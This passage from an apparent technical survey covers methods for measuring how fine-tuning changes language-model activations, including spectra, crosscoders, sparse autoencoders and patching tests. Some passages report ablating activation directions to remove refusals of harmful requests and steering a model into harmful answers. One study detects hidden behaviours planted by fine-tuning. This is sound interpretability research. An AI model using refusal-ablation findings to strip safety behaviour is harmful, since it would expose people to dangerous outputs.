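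The best evidence that the coordinates survive fine-tuning comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If the coordinates had rotated, a dictionary of directions learned from one model would not fit the other. For Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, researchers trained separate SAEs on the middle-layer residual streams of the base and chat models, using text from the Pile, a large pretraining corpus. They replaced one model's activations with the other model's SAE reconstruction of them, ran the remaining layers, and measured the next-token loss.

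In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the SAE trained on the base model gave nearly the same loss as the SAE trained on the chat model, though it used more latents per token. For scale, the loss was 1.70 with the original activations and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. Both SAEs did worse on the chat model's answers to about 50 instructions than on the Pile, but the base SAE was still close to the chat SAE.

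The SAEs did fail on the unusually long activations described above, which the researchers excluded from most tests. For Mistral, training the base SAE further on chat-model activations from 5 million tokens fixed this, whereas training an SAE from scratch used 800 million tokens. The SAEs also failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B model, whose weights differ by an unusually large amount.

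Transfer shows that the coordinates are broadly the same, but it is a coarse test for studying δ. An SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained, and that part can be larger than δ. If the reconstruction misses 10% of the variance and δ accounts for 2%, an SAE could transfer well without capturing any of δ.

Individual neurons are also stable. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for feed-forward neurons that respond to one person, place or work. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran varied prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and ranked all the neurons by how strongly and consistently they activated at the entity's last token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was the same after instruction tuning for 190 of the 200 entities, and its layer was the same for 191. For Barack Obama, it was neuron 10,941 in layer 2 in both models.

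This shows that the neurons kept their roles, but it doesn't rule out a rotation of the residual stream. If the weights that read from the stream rotated with it, every neuron would activate exactly as before. The comparison also covers only one base–instruct pair. Suppressing the top neuron selectively impaired recall for 131 of 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B, but for only 33 to 40 in each of four models from other families, so the evidence that these neurons affect recall is weaker in those families.

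Models are less likely to share coordinates after heavier training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested a reader trained on activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of the reader's networks describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The reader worked about equally well on a version of that model that had received one epoch of DPO through LoRA, which is direct but limited evidence about preference tuning. It was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, most likely because of that model's extra 5.5 trillion tokens of training, although its separate instruction tuning may have contributed.

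Ordinary fine-tuning can also make activations hard to compare. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along single directions with the base model's. In Gemma 3 1B, this disrupted the model even when the directions were controls. The researchers attributed the disruption to a substantial divergence between the two models' representations.

For a new model pair, one check is to insert the base model's activations at some layer into the tuned model and measure how much the loss rises. Another is to test whether an SAE trained on the base model also works on the tuned model. A third is to fit the best rotation between the two sets of activations (a Procrustes alignment) on half the tokens and measure how much of δ it removes on the other half. If the rotation removes most of δ, the main difference is a change of coordinates.

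### Controls to record from the start

Low dimension or sparsity in δ is hard to interpret without control differences to compare it with. Researchers can collect several such controls with little extra effort if they do so in the same run, at the same layers and positions.

The first control is the difference between two unrelated tokens in one model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* ran the base model on chat data and subtracted the activations at two random positions. It used these differences instead of random vectors because a random vector may point in a direction that later layers ignore, which makes almost any real direction look important by comparison. If the two tokens are independent, their difference is spread over directions exactly as the activations are. An effective rank for δ well below the control's suggests that the change is concentrated.

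The second control is a random weight change of equal norm. The researcher adds random noise to each weight matrix, scaled to the size of the real update, and records the resulting activation difference. Any structure in that difference comes from how the network passes changes forward, not from what the model learned. DPO leaves most weights unchanged, so shuffling the entries of each real update is a closer match than adding noise everywhere. Shuffling preserves the number of changed weights as well as the norm.

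To test whether the change is systematic, a researcher needs a second training run with another seed. Released models rarely come with one, so the researcher may have to repeat the preference stage on a small open model.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* adds a matched control model. For each model with a hidden behaviour, the researchers trained another on the same prompts, including the trigger for the behaviour, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections when the fine-tuned model was compared only with the base model also appeared with the control, so they came from training on those prompts and not from the hidden behaviour. For preference tuning, a comparable control is a model trained for the same number of steps on the same pairs with the preference labels shuffled.

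Finally, running the same model through the whole pipeline twice, with different batch sizes, should give a δ close to zero. Any remaining difference is numerical noise, so a δ of similar size between the base and fine-tuned models is not evidence that fine-tuning changed the activations.

### A checklist for a methods section

- Identify both checkpoints and list every training stage between them. If supervised fine-tuning is among them, the result is not specific to preference tuning.
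- Confirm that both models received identical token numbers, including BOS and any template tokens.
- Look for separate results on plain and templated text, and for the proportions of any mixture.
- Find out which model, if either, wrote the answers in the texts.
- Check whether the first tokens and other very long activations are in the data, and whether the main result survives without them.
- Count distinct differences instead of prompts wherever all the texts begin the same way.
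- Check how the researchers scaled δ, and whether the last layer's vector comes from before or after the final normalisation.
- Look for a test of shared coordinates on this model pair, especially after long training.
- Compare each number for δ with the same number for unrelated tokens and for a random weight change.
- Treat a claim about preference tuning in general as untested if it rests on one training run.

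## Measuring how many dimensions the difference occupies

Whether δ lies in few directions depends on how its variance is spread. To measure the spread, collect δ at one layer for N tokens, subtract the average difference μ, and compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σₙ (δₙ − μ)(δₙ − μ)ᵀ.

The covariance matrix of the activation difference δ has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, which are the variances of δ along d perpendicular directions called the principal components. This list of eigenvalues, the covariance spectrum, has thousands of entries for most current models, so papers usually reduce it to one number, and their conclusions can depend on which number they choose.

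### The measures

Let pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ be the share of the variance along component i.

- **Participation ratio:** 1 / Σ pᵢ², which equals (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².
- **Entropy effective rank:** exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).
- **Components for 90% of the variance:** the smallest k for which p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9. Some papers use 95% or 99%.
- **Stable rank:** 1 / p₁, which depends only on the largest component's share.

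If k directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the participation ratio, the entropy effective rank and the stable rank all equal k. They disagree when a few directions have large variances and many have small ones, because the small variances count most in the entropy effective rank, less in the participation ratio and least in the stable rank. The same formulas work for any matrix, including a weight update, with squared singular values in place of the variances.

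Two different measures are called the entropy effective rank. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes it from shares of variance, as above. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) uses shares of the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. The second version gives higher values for the same data.

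### A smaller difference can have more dimensions

Suppose the activations have four uncorrelated directions, with variances 100, 1, 1 and 1 in both models. The two models' activations correlate at 0.999 along the first direction and 0.9 along the other three. The variance identity given earlier, 2σ²(1 − ρ), gives δ a variance of 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 along the first direction and 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 along each of the others.

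| | Activations | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 103 | 0.8 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 | 4 |
| Entropy effective rank, from variances | 1.18 | 4 |
| Entropy effective rank, from singular values | 2.21 | 4 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 1 | 4 |

δ has less than 1% of the activations' variance, but it fills all four dimensions evenly, while the activations lie almost on a line. A paper therefore has to report both size and dimension. Real activations often have a few dominant directions too, partly because of the very long vectors on early tokens, so δ may well turn out to have the higher ratio in a real model.

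### Removing the mean

Averaging δ over prompts gives a single vector, so an analysis of that average cannot show that the change is one-dimensional.

The average also matters when a researcher keeps every δ separate. Without subtracting μ, the researcher gets the spectrum of C + μμᵀ, where a large μ shows up as one dominant direction. Suppose μ has squared length 9, and the rest of δ has a total variance of 1 spread evenly over 100 directions, with μ pointing along one of them. Without centring, the participation ratio is 1.2 and one component accounts for 90% of the total. With centring, the ratio is 100 and it takes 90 components to reach 90%. Both results are correct, because training added a large constant shift and a small change that varies across many directions. To see both, a reader needs the centred spectrum and the share of δ's total squared length that comes from μ.

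Agreement between two models can also come from their mean activations. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) measured how closely activations on 500 neutral dialogues pointed along each of 171 emotion vectors, in base and tuned models of three sizes. At 9 billion parameters, the base and tuned measurements correlated at 0.9993 across the emotions. Subtracting each model's mean activation lowered the correlation to −0.12, and a few high-variance dimensions accounted for the disagreement. After the same subtraction, the correlations at the other two sizes were still 0.83 and 0.95.

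The number of tokens also limits how many dimensions can be measured, because N centred differences span at most N − 1 dimensions. For independent Gaussian data, the measured participation ratio is roughly 1 / (1/R + 1/N), where R is the true ratio. A true ratio of 1,000 would measure about 167 with 200 prompts and about 950 with 20,000. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so the effective N is smaller than the token count. Any control has to use the same number of tokens as δ.

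### Weight updates against random noise

Much of the evidence on how many dimensions fine-tuning uses comes from the rank of a weight matrix W, its update ΔW or the raw activations, rather than the rank of the activation difference δ. The rank of any one of these does not determine the rank of the others.

To interpret rank figures for ΔW, Altaf computed the same figures for random matrices of the same shape. Altaf fine-tuned two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instruction data and on the same number of tokens of Wikipedia text, Python code, and Wikipedia text with its words shuffled. For these runs, the noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

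One measure of rank counts the singular values above 1% of the largest. By this count, the update from instruction tuning in Qwen had 97% of the maximum rank, against 99.6% for noise, and Altaf's first impression was that fine-tuning looked almost like noise. But the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its top direction held 4.2% of the energy, against 0.6% for noise. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones that together held most of the energy. Mukherjee and colleagues used a similar count when they found that a DPO update had 99.8% of the maximum rank. Because noise scores about as high, this result reveals little about how concentrated the update was.

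Concentration was not specific to instruction tuning either. In Qwen, the stable rank as a fraction of its maximum was 0.097 for instruction data, 0.093 for Wikipedia and 0.094 for code. The three differed more in SmolLM2, with instruction data in the middle. Shuffled text gave the most concentrated update in both models, and Altaf could not explain why.

The preference experiment started from the instruction-tuned Qwen model and ran DPO on 10,000 pairs. A control used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no net preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and the control 51%. Yet the two updates had almost the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055. The 16 strongest directions of the two updates overlapped by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between two real DPO runs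 with different seeds was 0.28, while random subspaces would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04.

So almost nothing in the shape or the main directions of this DPO update came from the preferences. I would not generalise far from this result, which comes from one small model that learned the preferences only modestly, and the control still shared half its labels with the real run. But the two models behaved differently, so the preferences must have been encoded in a part of the update that these measures don't capture. The same measures could also miss the effect of preferences on δ, so its spectrum needs the same control.

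Altaf also measured thirteen released pairs of models, and a mistake in the choice of checkpoints nearly went unnoticed. The supervised checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B does not descend from the main release of the base model. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.00 with that release, but 0.995 with a mid-training checkpoint on a separate branch. The difference between the two unrelated models still had a normal-looking stable rank of 0.077, against 0.080 for the real supervised update. Computing the cosine between the weights takes minutes and would catch this error before anyone collected activations.

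For the same model, the real DPO and reinforcement learning updates were each less than 0.5% of the size of the weights. Only 13% of the DPO update's singular values and 3% of the reinforcement learning update's exceeded what rounding to bfloat16 could produce, so Altaf drew no conclusion about preference training from these updates.

### Does an unchanged rank show that post-training is superficial?

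Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices W of released base and instruct models and found that the entropy effective rank of W stayed at about 85% of the maximum. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial, changing little beyond style and format.

Altaf reproduced the measurement and then tested the effect of random updates. In one version, Altaf added Gaussian noise to each attention and feed-forward matrix of the Qwen3-0.6B base model, scaled to the norm of the real post-training update to that matrix. Another version kept the real update's singular values and randomised only its directions. The table compares the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and on perplexity for Wikipedia text (lower is better).

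| Model | Change in the effective rank of W | GSM8K accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 59.5% | 18.1 |
| Base + Gaussian update | 0.50% | 4.1% and 4.8% (two draws) | 33.1 |
| Base + real singular values, random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% | 33.1 |
| Instruct (base + real update) | 0.13% | 64.5% | 50.1 |

The rank of W barely changed in any of these cases, although one update produced a working assistant and the others broke the model. Small changes are expected because adding ΔW can shift each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, and in the seven base–instruct pairs that Altaf compared, the updates were only 1% to 13% of the size of the weights. An almost unchanged rank therefore can't show whether post-training is superficial or deep. However, the real updates changed the rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than random ones did, so they had some structure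 that noise lacks.

Perplexity is no better as a test of damage here. The real update raised it more than the random ones did, because an instruct model no longer predicts plain web text well. The GSM8K comparison is cleaner, but it comes from one model and one task.

The third row of the table matters most for research on δ. Two updates with identical spectra had opposite effects, which is possible because a spectrum gives the strength of each direction but not the direction itself.

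Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit that shrinks the weakest directions of ΔW, with a cutoff set by its effective rank. The cutoff is so high that the edit leaves 98.9% of the update's energy untouched, and Altaf found no measurable effect on GSM8K. Scaling the whole update down to 75% on average raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues had reported that their edit gained about five points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Altaf measured a gain of less than one point. That measurement was uncertain by about three points either way, and Altaf used different prompts and length limits, so a small gain is still possible.

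### What stays the same in the weights

Other studies also find that the spectrum of W changes little and that the useful change lies elsewhere. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 12 post-training sequences in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took the singular value decomposition of each pretrained matrix, W₀ = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ, and expressed the update in the same coordinates as P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀. The diagonal of P changes the strength of existing input–output routes, and the off-diagonal entries connect existing inputs to different outputs. A remainder, which exists only for non-square matrices, reaches directions the original matrix did not use.

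The singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 in every case. Two sorted lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway, so this figure should also be compared with the figure for a random update. The researchers got stronger, causal evidence by deleting the diagonal part of each update in the 25 training stages that had improved average accuracy on five maths benchmarks by at least one point. In 24 of them, the model stayed within 4.3 points of the version with the full update. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and tended to fall into long loops of reconsidering its answer.

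This is stronger evidence about reasoning than about preferences. The DPO stage of one model, Zephyr, improved its maths scores by less than a point, so Qi and colleagues left that stage out of their main comparison.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, studied instruction tuning and training on long chains of reasoning. They found that post-training multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor across layers and rotated the left and right singular vectors of each matrix in nearly the same way. δ can still occupy many dimensions when the spectrum keeps a similar shape, because scaling W alone would add a change with as many dimensions as W's output, as in the earlier example of a uniform 10% increase.

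### The dimension of the activations themselves

Measurements on raw activations get closer to δ, but they still describe each model separately. In *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, Kim (2026) counted the principal components needed to reconstruct the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, as a fraction of the block's width. Across the 58 models scanned, this fraction was usually highest in the middle layers. Post-training changed the spread of the fractions across layers by at most 10%, while one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a spread 26% below that of its base.

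The spread measures how much the dimension varies across layers. It would stay the same if every layer's fraction rose by the same amount, so a stable spread does not show that the dimension itself was stable, let alone that the active directions stayed the same.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that instruction tuning lowered the effective dimension of activations near the prediction step in matched pairs of models. A high-dimensional change can cause such a drop. Suppose the base model's activations have variance 10 in one direction and variance 1 in each of fifty others, which gives a participation ratio of 24. If tuning removes the variance in those fifty directions and leaves the first unchanged, the ratio falls to 1. The activation difference δ then lies in the fifty directions and has a ratio of 50.

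### Direct measurements of δ

Few studies have measured the spectrum of δ. The most direct measurement I know of is in Nakamura (2026), *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, which compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. Nakamura ran 200 harmful requests through both versions of each model with the same chat template and took δ at the last prompt token. Averaged over layers, 95% of the squared length of δ was in 12 components for Llama (out of 4,096 dimensions), 17 for Gemma and 16 for Qwen (out of 3,584 each).

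Those figures include the mean. Once Nakamura subtracted it, the counts rose to 78, 76 and 80. The apparent low rank therefore came mostly from one constant shift, and the rest of the difference was spread over many more directions.

The counts also depended on the inputs. When only the instruct model received the chat template, the uncentred counts were about 46, 34 and 34, so formatting alone made δ look two to four times higher-dimensional. With matched templates and harmless factual questions, they were about 24, 34 and 18. Nakamura also built difference matrices for ordinary contrasts in Llama and Gemma, such as English against French. Their ranks were two to three times that of the safety matrix, but still only about 1% of the available dimensions. Low rank is common for concepts that a model represents linearly and is not specific to safety training.

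I would treat the centred counts as lower bounds, because 200 prompts allow a maximum of 199 and the counts reach about 40% of that. Nakamura checked that the uncentred count levelled off as the sample grew. At one middle layer of Llama, it was 9 with 50 prompts, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. The measurements use the last prompt token, which is the same for every prompt under a template, and this probably enlarges the constant part of the difference. The averages over layers also hide large differences between layers. In Qwen, the uncentred count was 5 at layer 13 and 49 at layer 24.

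None of this separates preference tuning from supervised fine-tuning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, come closer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. At each layer they fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it,

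h_after ≈ A h_before + b,

and measured the effective rank of A − I, where I is the identity matrix. With supervised training, this rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, it kept rising to the last layer. The researchers suggest that training on pairs led to more varied outputs.

Under the fitted map, δ ≈ (A − I)h + b, and its covariance is (A − I)Σ(A − I)ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations h. If a few directions dominate Σ, the effective dimension of δ can be much lower than the rank of A − I. Neither that rank nor the covariance of δ includes the constant b, which could be the largest part of the change.

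This may explain why Pan and colleagues' result looks so different from the cosines above 0.9 that Raina and colleagues measured between final-layer δ and its average. At a cosine of 0.9, the average direction accounts for 81% of a vector's squared length, and the remaining 19% could be spread over hundreds of directions. A large constant shift with a varied remainder would fit both results, although they come from different models and training data.

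The literature appears to contain no direct spectra of δ for the general preference stage of a released chat model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares successive SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. It reports the size of the activation change and its effect on predicted tokens, but not how many directions the change occupies. Developers have released suitable checkpoints, so measuring this would take little compute. The experiment would need the centred spectrum at each layer, the share held by the mean, and the same measurements for a label-swapped DPO run.

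### Large variance does not mean large effect

Even a well-measured spectrum only shows how much δ varies along each component, and the model's behaviour may depend on other directions. Nakamura tested this by removing the top components of δ from the instruct models' activations, over a band of middle layers, and counting how often the models still refused 100 harmful requests. In Gemma, removing the first component ended nearly all refusals. In Llama, removing the first component lowered the refusal rate from 97% to 84%, and when only the second was removed the rate was 99%. Removing the top three gave 80%, and removing the top five gave 92%. Removing the top twenty gave 10%, compared with 87% for twenty random directions. The subspace spanned by the top twenty components clearly matters for refusal in Llama, but a component's variance is a poor guide to its importance.

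Steering can also be used to count directions by their effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, averaged δ over prompts and tokens, and added the result to the base model. The steered model gave harmful answers on unrelated topics. When they projected the steering vectors onto subspaces of increasing dimension k, the effect grew quickly up to about k = 4 and levelled off at k = 10. Because the average at each layer is a single vector, this curve shows how many dimensions of a chosen subspace are needed to reproduce the average's effect, not how many dimensions δ occupied before averaging. The fine-tuning was also narrow and supervised, so we cannot infer the corresponding number for preference tuning from this result.

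Low-rank effects may have a more general cause, which is that trained models transmit small changes strongly in only a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts studied how small changes to the residual stream travel through a model. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to get the effect of an early change on the final state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy effective rank of this product was 6.7, so only about seven of 4,096 input directions strongly affect the final state. The effective rank was 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 for OLMo 3 7B. It was about 326 for OLMo with its initial random weights, so the bottleneck comes mostly from training.

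With this bottleneck, almost any small change in the early layers would reach the output in only a few directions, whether it came from preference tuning, training on Wikipedia or noise. The bottleneck is weaker for changes in later layers. In Llama, the last layer alone had an effective rank of about 436. The surviving directions may also differ between texts, in which case δ pooled over many texts could occupy far more than seven dimensions.

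A claim that preference tuning has a low-rank effect on the output needs a comparison with random changes of the same size at the same layer, and so does Chaudhury's low-rank patching result for Llama 3.2 1B.

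## Breaking the differences into sparse features

A change can have a high effective rank and still be sparse on each token, as in the earlier example of a thousand rare topics. Sparse dictionaries can detect this structure and split δ into parts that a researcher can try to name and then test by steering.

Researchers have trained such dictionaries on both models' activations together, on the chat model's activations alone, or on δ. The choice affects which changes a method can detect and which it detects falsely.

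### Crosscoders

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse dictionary with one set of strengths and two sets of directions. At each token, an encoder takes the activations of both models and computes one strength fⱼ for each latent j. The crosscoder then rebuilds the base activation from vectors bⱼ and the chat activation from vectors cⱼ. Leaving out the constant terms,

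ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ bⱼ and ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ cⱼ.

Subtracting the two gives an estimate of the activation difference, Σ fⱼ(cⱼ − bⱼ). A latent with the same vector for both models contributes nothing to this estimate.

The original version minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖).

The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding the two lengths separately produces latents that belong to only one model. Shortening bⱼ by a given amount lowers the sum by that amount, however short bⱼ already is. With the joint length √(‖bⱼ‖² + ‖cⱼ‖²), shortening bⱼ would barely lower the penalty once bⱼ was much shorter than cⱼ, so the penalty would do little to push bⱼ all the way to zero.

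Researchers then sort the latents by their relative norm difference,

½ (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖bⱼ‖, ‖cⱼ‖)).

A latent's score is 1 if its base vector is zero, 0 if its chat vector is zero, and 0.5 if the two have equal length. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, about halfway through the network. They called a latent "chat-only" if its score was at least 0.9, and 3,176 qualified. Most of these represented something the base model also had, so the count is higher than the number of concepts that chat training added.

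### How a shared concept comes to look new

One reason a latent can wrongly look chat-only is complete shrinkage, in which the L1 penalty forces its base vector to zero although the concept is present in the base model. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same unit vector, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.45 in the base model. Suppose also that the latent's strength is fixed at 1 wherever the concept occurs, and that the penalty weight λ is 1. The best length y for the base vector minimises (0.45 − y)² + y. This expression has slope 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 at y = 0 and rises from there, so the best length is zero. For the chat vector, (1 − y)² + y is smallest at y = 0.5. The latent therefore looks chat-only, and the base model's representation of the concept is left in the reconstruction error.

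The other cause is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same vector d and the same strength α. One shared latent has a penalty of λα(‖d‖ + ‖d‖). The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, both active at strength α. Each has a penalty of λα‖d‖, so the total penalty and the reconstruction are unchanged. The L1 loss therefore doesn't favour the shared latent.

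Decoupling becomes more likely when the two models use the concept on overlapping but different texts. A clear description would then need three latents, one for texts where both models use the concept, one for texts where only the chat model does, and one for texts where only the base model does. Two latents, one covering all the chat model's uses and the other all the base model's, achieve the same loss with one fewer dictionary latent.

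Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent some concepts identically but use them on different inputs. This may also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, often active on similar texts. In their simulations, concepts that the two models rarely used at the same time produced equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model.

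### Latent scaling

To find such errors, Minder and colleagues tested how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. Take a latent with chat vector c and strengths fᵢ on tokens i = 1, …, n, and let hᵢ be the activations of either model. The task is to find the multiple β of the latent that best fits them, which means minimising

Σ ‖β fᵢ c − hᵢ‖² = β²‖c‖² Σ fᵢ² − 2β Σ fᵢ⟨c, hᵢ⟩ + Σ ‖hᵢ‖².

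Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ fᵢ⟨c, hᵢ⟩ / (‖c‖² Σ fᵢ²).

The test statistic is the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. It is near 0 if the latent explains only the chat model and near 1 if it explains both equally well. As a simple case, suppose c has length 1, the latent is either off or on at strength 1, and the concept adds α along c whenever it is present. Then each model's β is α times the proportion of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present in that model.

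Two variants of the ratio distinguish the two causes. The error ratio tests for shrinkage by replacing hᵢ with what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. In the shrinkage example, this leaves 0.45 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.45. The reconstruction ratio tests for decoupling by replacing hᵢ with the crosscoder's reconstruction. In the decoupling example, both reconstructions contain the concept at equal strength, so the ratio is 1. The researchers accepted a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

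The table gives their results for five model pairs, where a single ratio above 0.6 marks a false detection. It also includes BatchTopK crosscoders, which limit the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty.

| Model pair | L1: latents in the fine-tuned model only | False | BatchTopK: latents in the fine-tuned model only | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
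| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

A paper that counts "new" features with an L1 crosscoder and does not run this check is probably counting mostly errors.

### What BatchTopK fixes and what it leaves

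For a batch of n tokens, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the nk largest values of fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖) across all tokens and latents and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents therefore varies by token but averages k. The loss no longer penalises the lengths of the vectors, which removes the cause of shrinkage. The limit also discourages decoupling, because two active latents take up two of the nk places, where a single latent would take up one.

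On Gemma, the BatchTopK version had fewer chat-only latents by relative norm but more by latent scaling, where 979 of its latents had a ratio below 0.4, compared with 201 in the other version. Many of the chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One had an activation of 57 on the question "When were you scared?" and only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it responds mainly to questions about the model's own experiences. Another was active on a hostile remark about French people but not at all on a request for bomb-making instructions, which activated a different refusal latent.

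BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over a chat-only latent with a benefit of 1.0. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model to remove this bias. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of latents that passed the scaling test.

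The bias also affects what the exclusive latents represent. In preliminary work at Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned one and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated kinds of text. Simulated data reproduced the difference when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. When capacity is short, an exclusive latent has to cover several things to be worth including. They addressed this by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, with identical vectors for both models and a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The lower penalty lets these latents absorb common content, and most of the remaining exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning.

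The zeros in the table may partly reflect this bias. Further reinforcement learning certainly changed the Qwen model, but it produced no latent that was both important enough to be included and absent from the earlier version. At a looser threshold of 0.6, latent scaling found 22 latents that were weaker in the earlier version.

### Training on the chat model or on δ

Latent scaling does not require a crosscoder. Some of the same researchers trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and used latent scaling to find the latents that the base model lacked. They also trained a diff-SAE, which is the same kind of dictionary trained on δ, with the loss

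‖δ − Σ fⱼ dⱼ‖²

and a limit of k active latents per token on average. Both methods found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and the latents were easy to interpret.

They used a four-step patching test, which Minder and colleagues had developed for crosscoders, to measure how much of the behavioural difference each dictionary captured.

1. Run the same text through both models and store the activations at layer 13.
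2. Compute the dictionary's reconstruction of the difference, δ̂. For a crosscoder, this is ĥ_chat − ĥ_base.
3. Insert h_base + δ̂ into the chat model at layer 13, in place of its own activations, and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distribution and the chat model's normal one.

Inserting h_base alone gives the starting divergence, D₀. If the divergence after adding the reconstruction δ̂ is D, the reconstruction recovers a proportion 1 − D/D₀. Repeating the test with h_base + (δ − δ̂), which adds the dictionary's error instead, measures what the reconstruction missed.

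| Inserted with the base activation | KL gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Crosscoder reconstruction | 60% |
| Crosscoder error | 60% |
| Diff-SAE reconstruction | 88% |
| Diff-SAE error | 30% |

So the crosscoder's error contained as much behaviourally relevant information as its reconstruction, whereas the diff-SAE captured most of that information in its reconstruction. One reason is that a crosscoder uses its capacity to reconstruct whole activations. If the activation difference δ has 5% of the variance of the activations and the crosscoder leaves 15% of that variance unexplained, it can have a low loss and still miss most of δ.

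The percentages for reconstruction and error add up to more than 100 because KL divergence is not linear. For small gaps, it grows roughly with the square of the remaining distance, so adding either half of δ alone would leave a quarter of the divergence and recover 75%.

The test also starts from a narrower gap than the one between the base and chat models, because the layers after layer 13 come from the chat model in every condition. The gap therefore includes only the effect of changes up to layer 13, so recovering 88% of it does not mean that the diff-SAE explains 88% of what chat training did. Recovery also varies with position in the reply. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder experiments, the reconstruction recovered 59% of the gap over whole responses but 78% over nine tokens near the start.

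The diff-SAE's advantage was larger when the test used only chat-specific latents. With only latents whose scaling ratio was below 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder and the chat SAE recovered about 10–20% of the gap, and the diff-SAE about 40–60%. The diff-SAE had many more latents below those thresholds, which might have explained its lead, so the researchers trained a much smaller one with 2,304 latents, as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and still 100 active per token. It recovered 37% with latents below 0.3, 55% with latents below 0.6 and 82% with all of them, so dictionary size explains little of the advantage.

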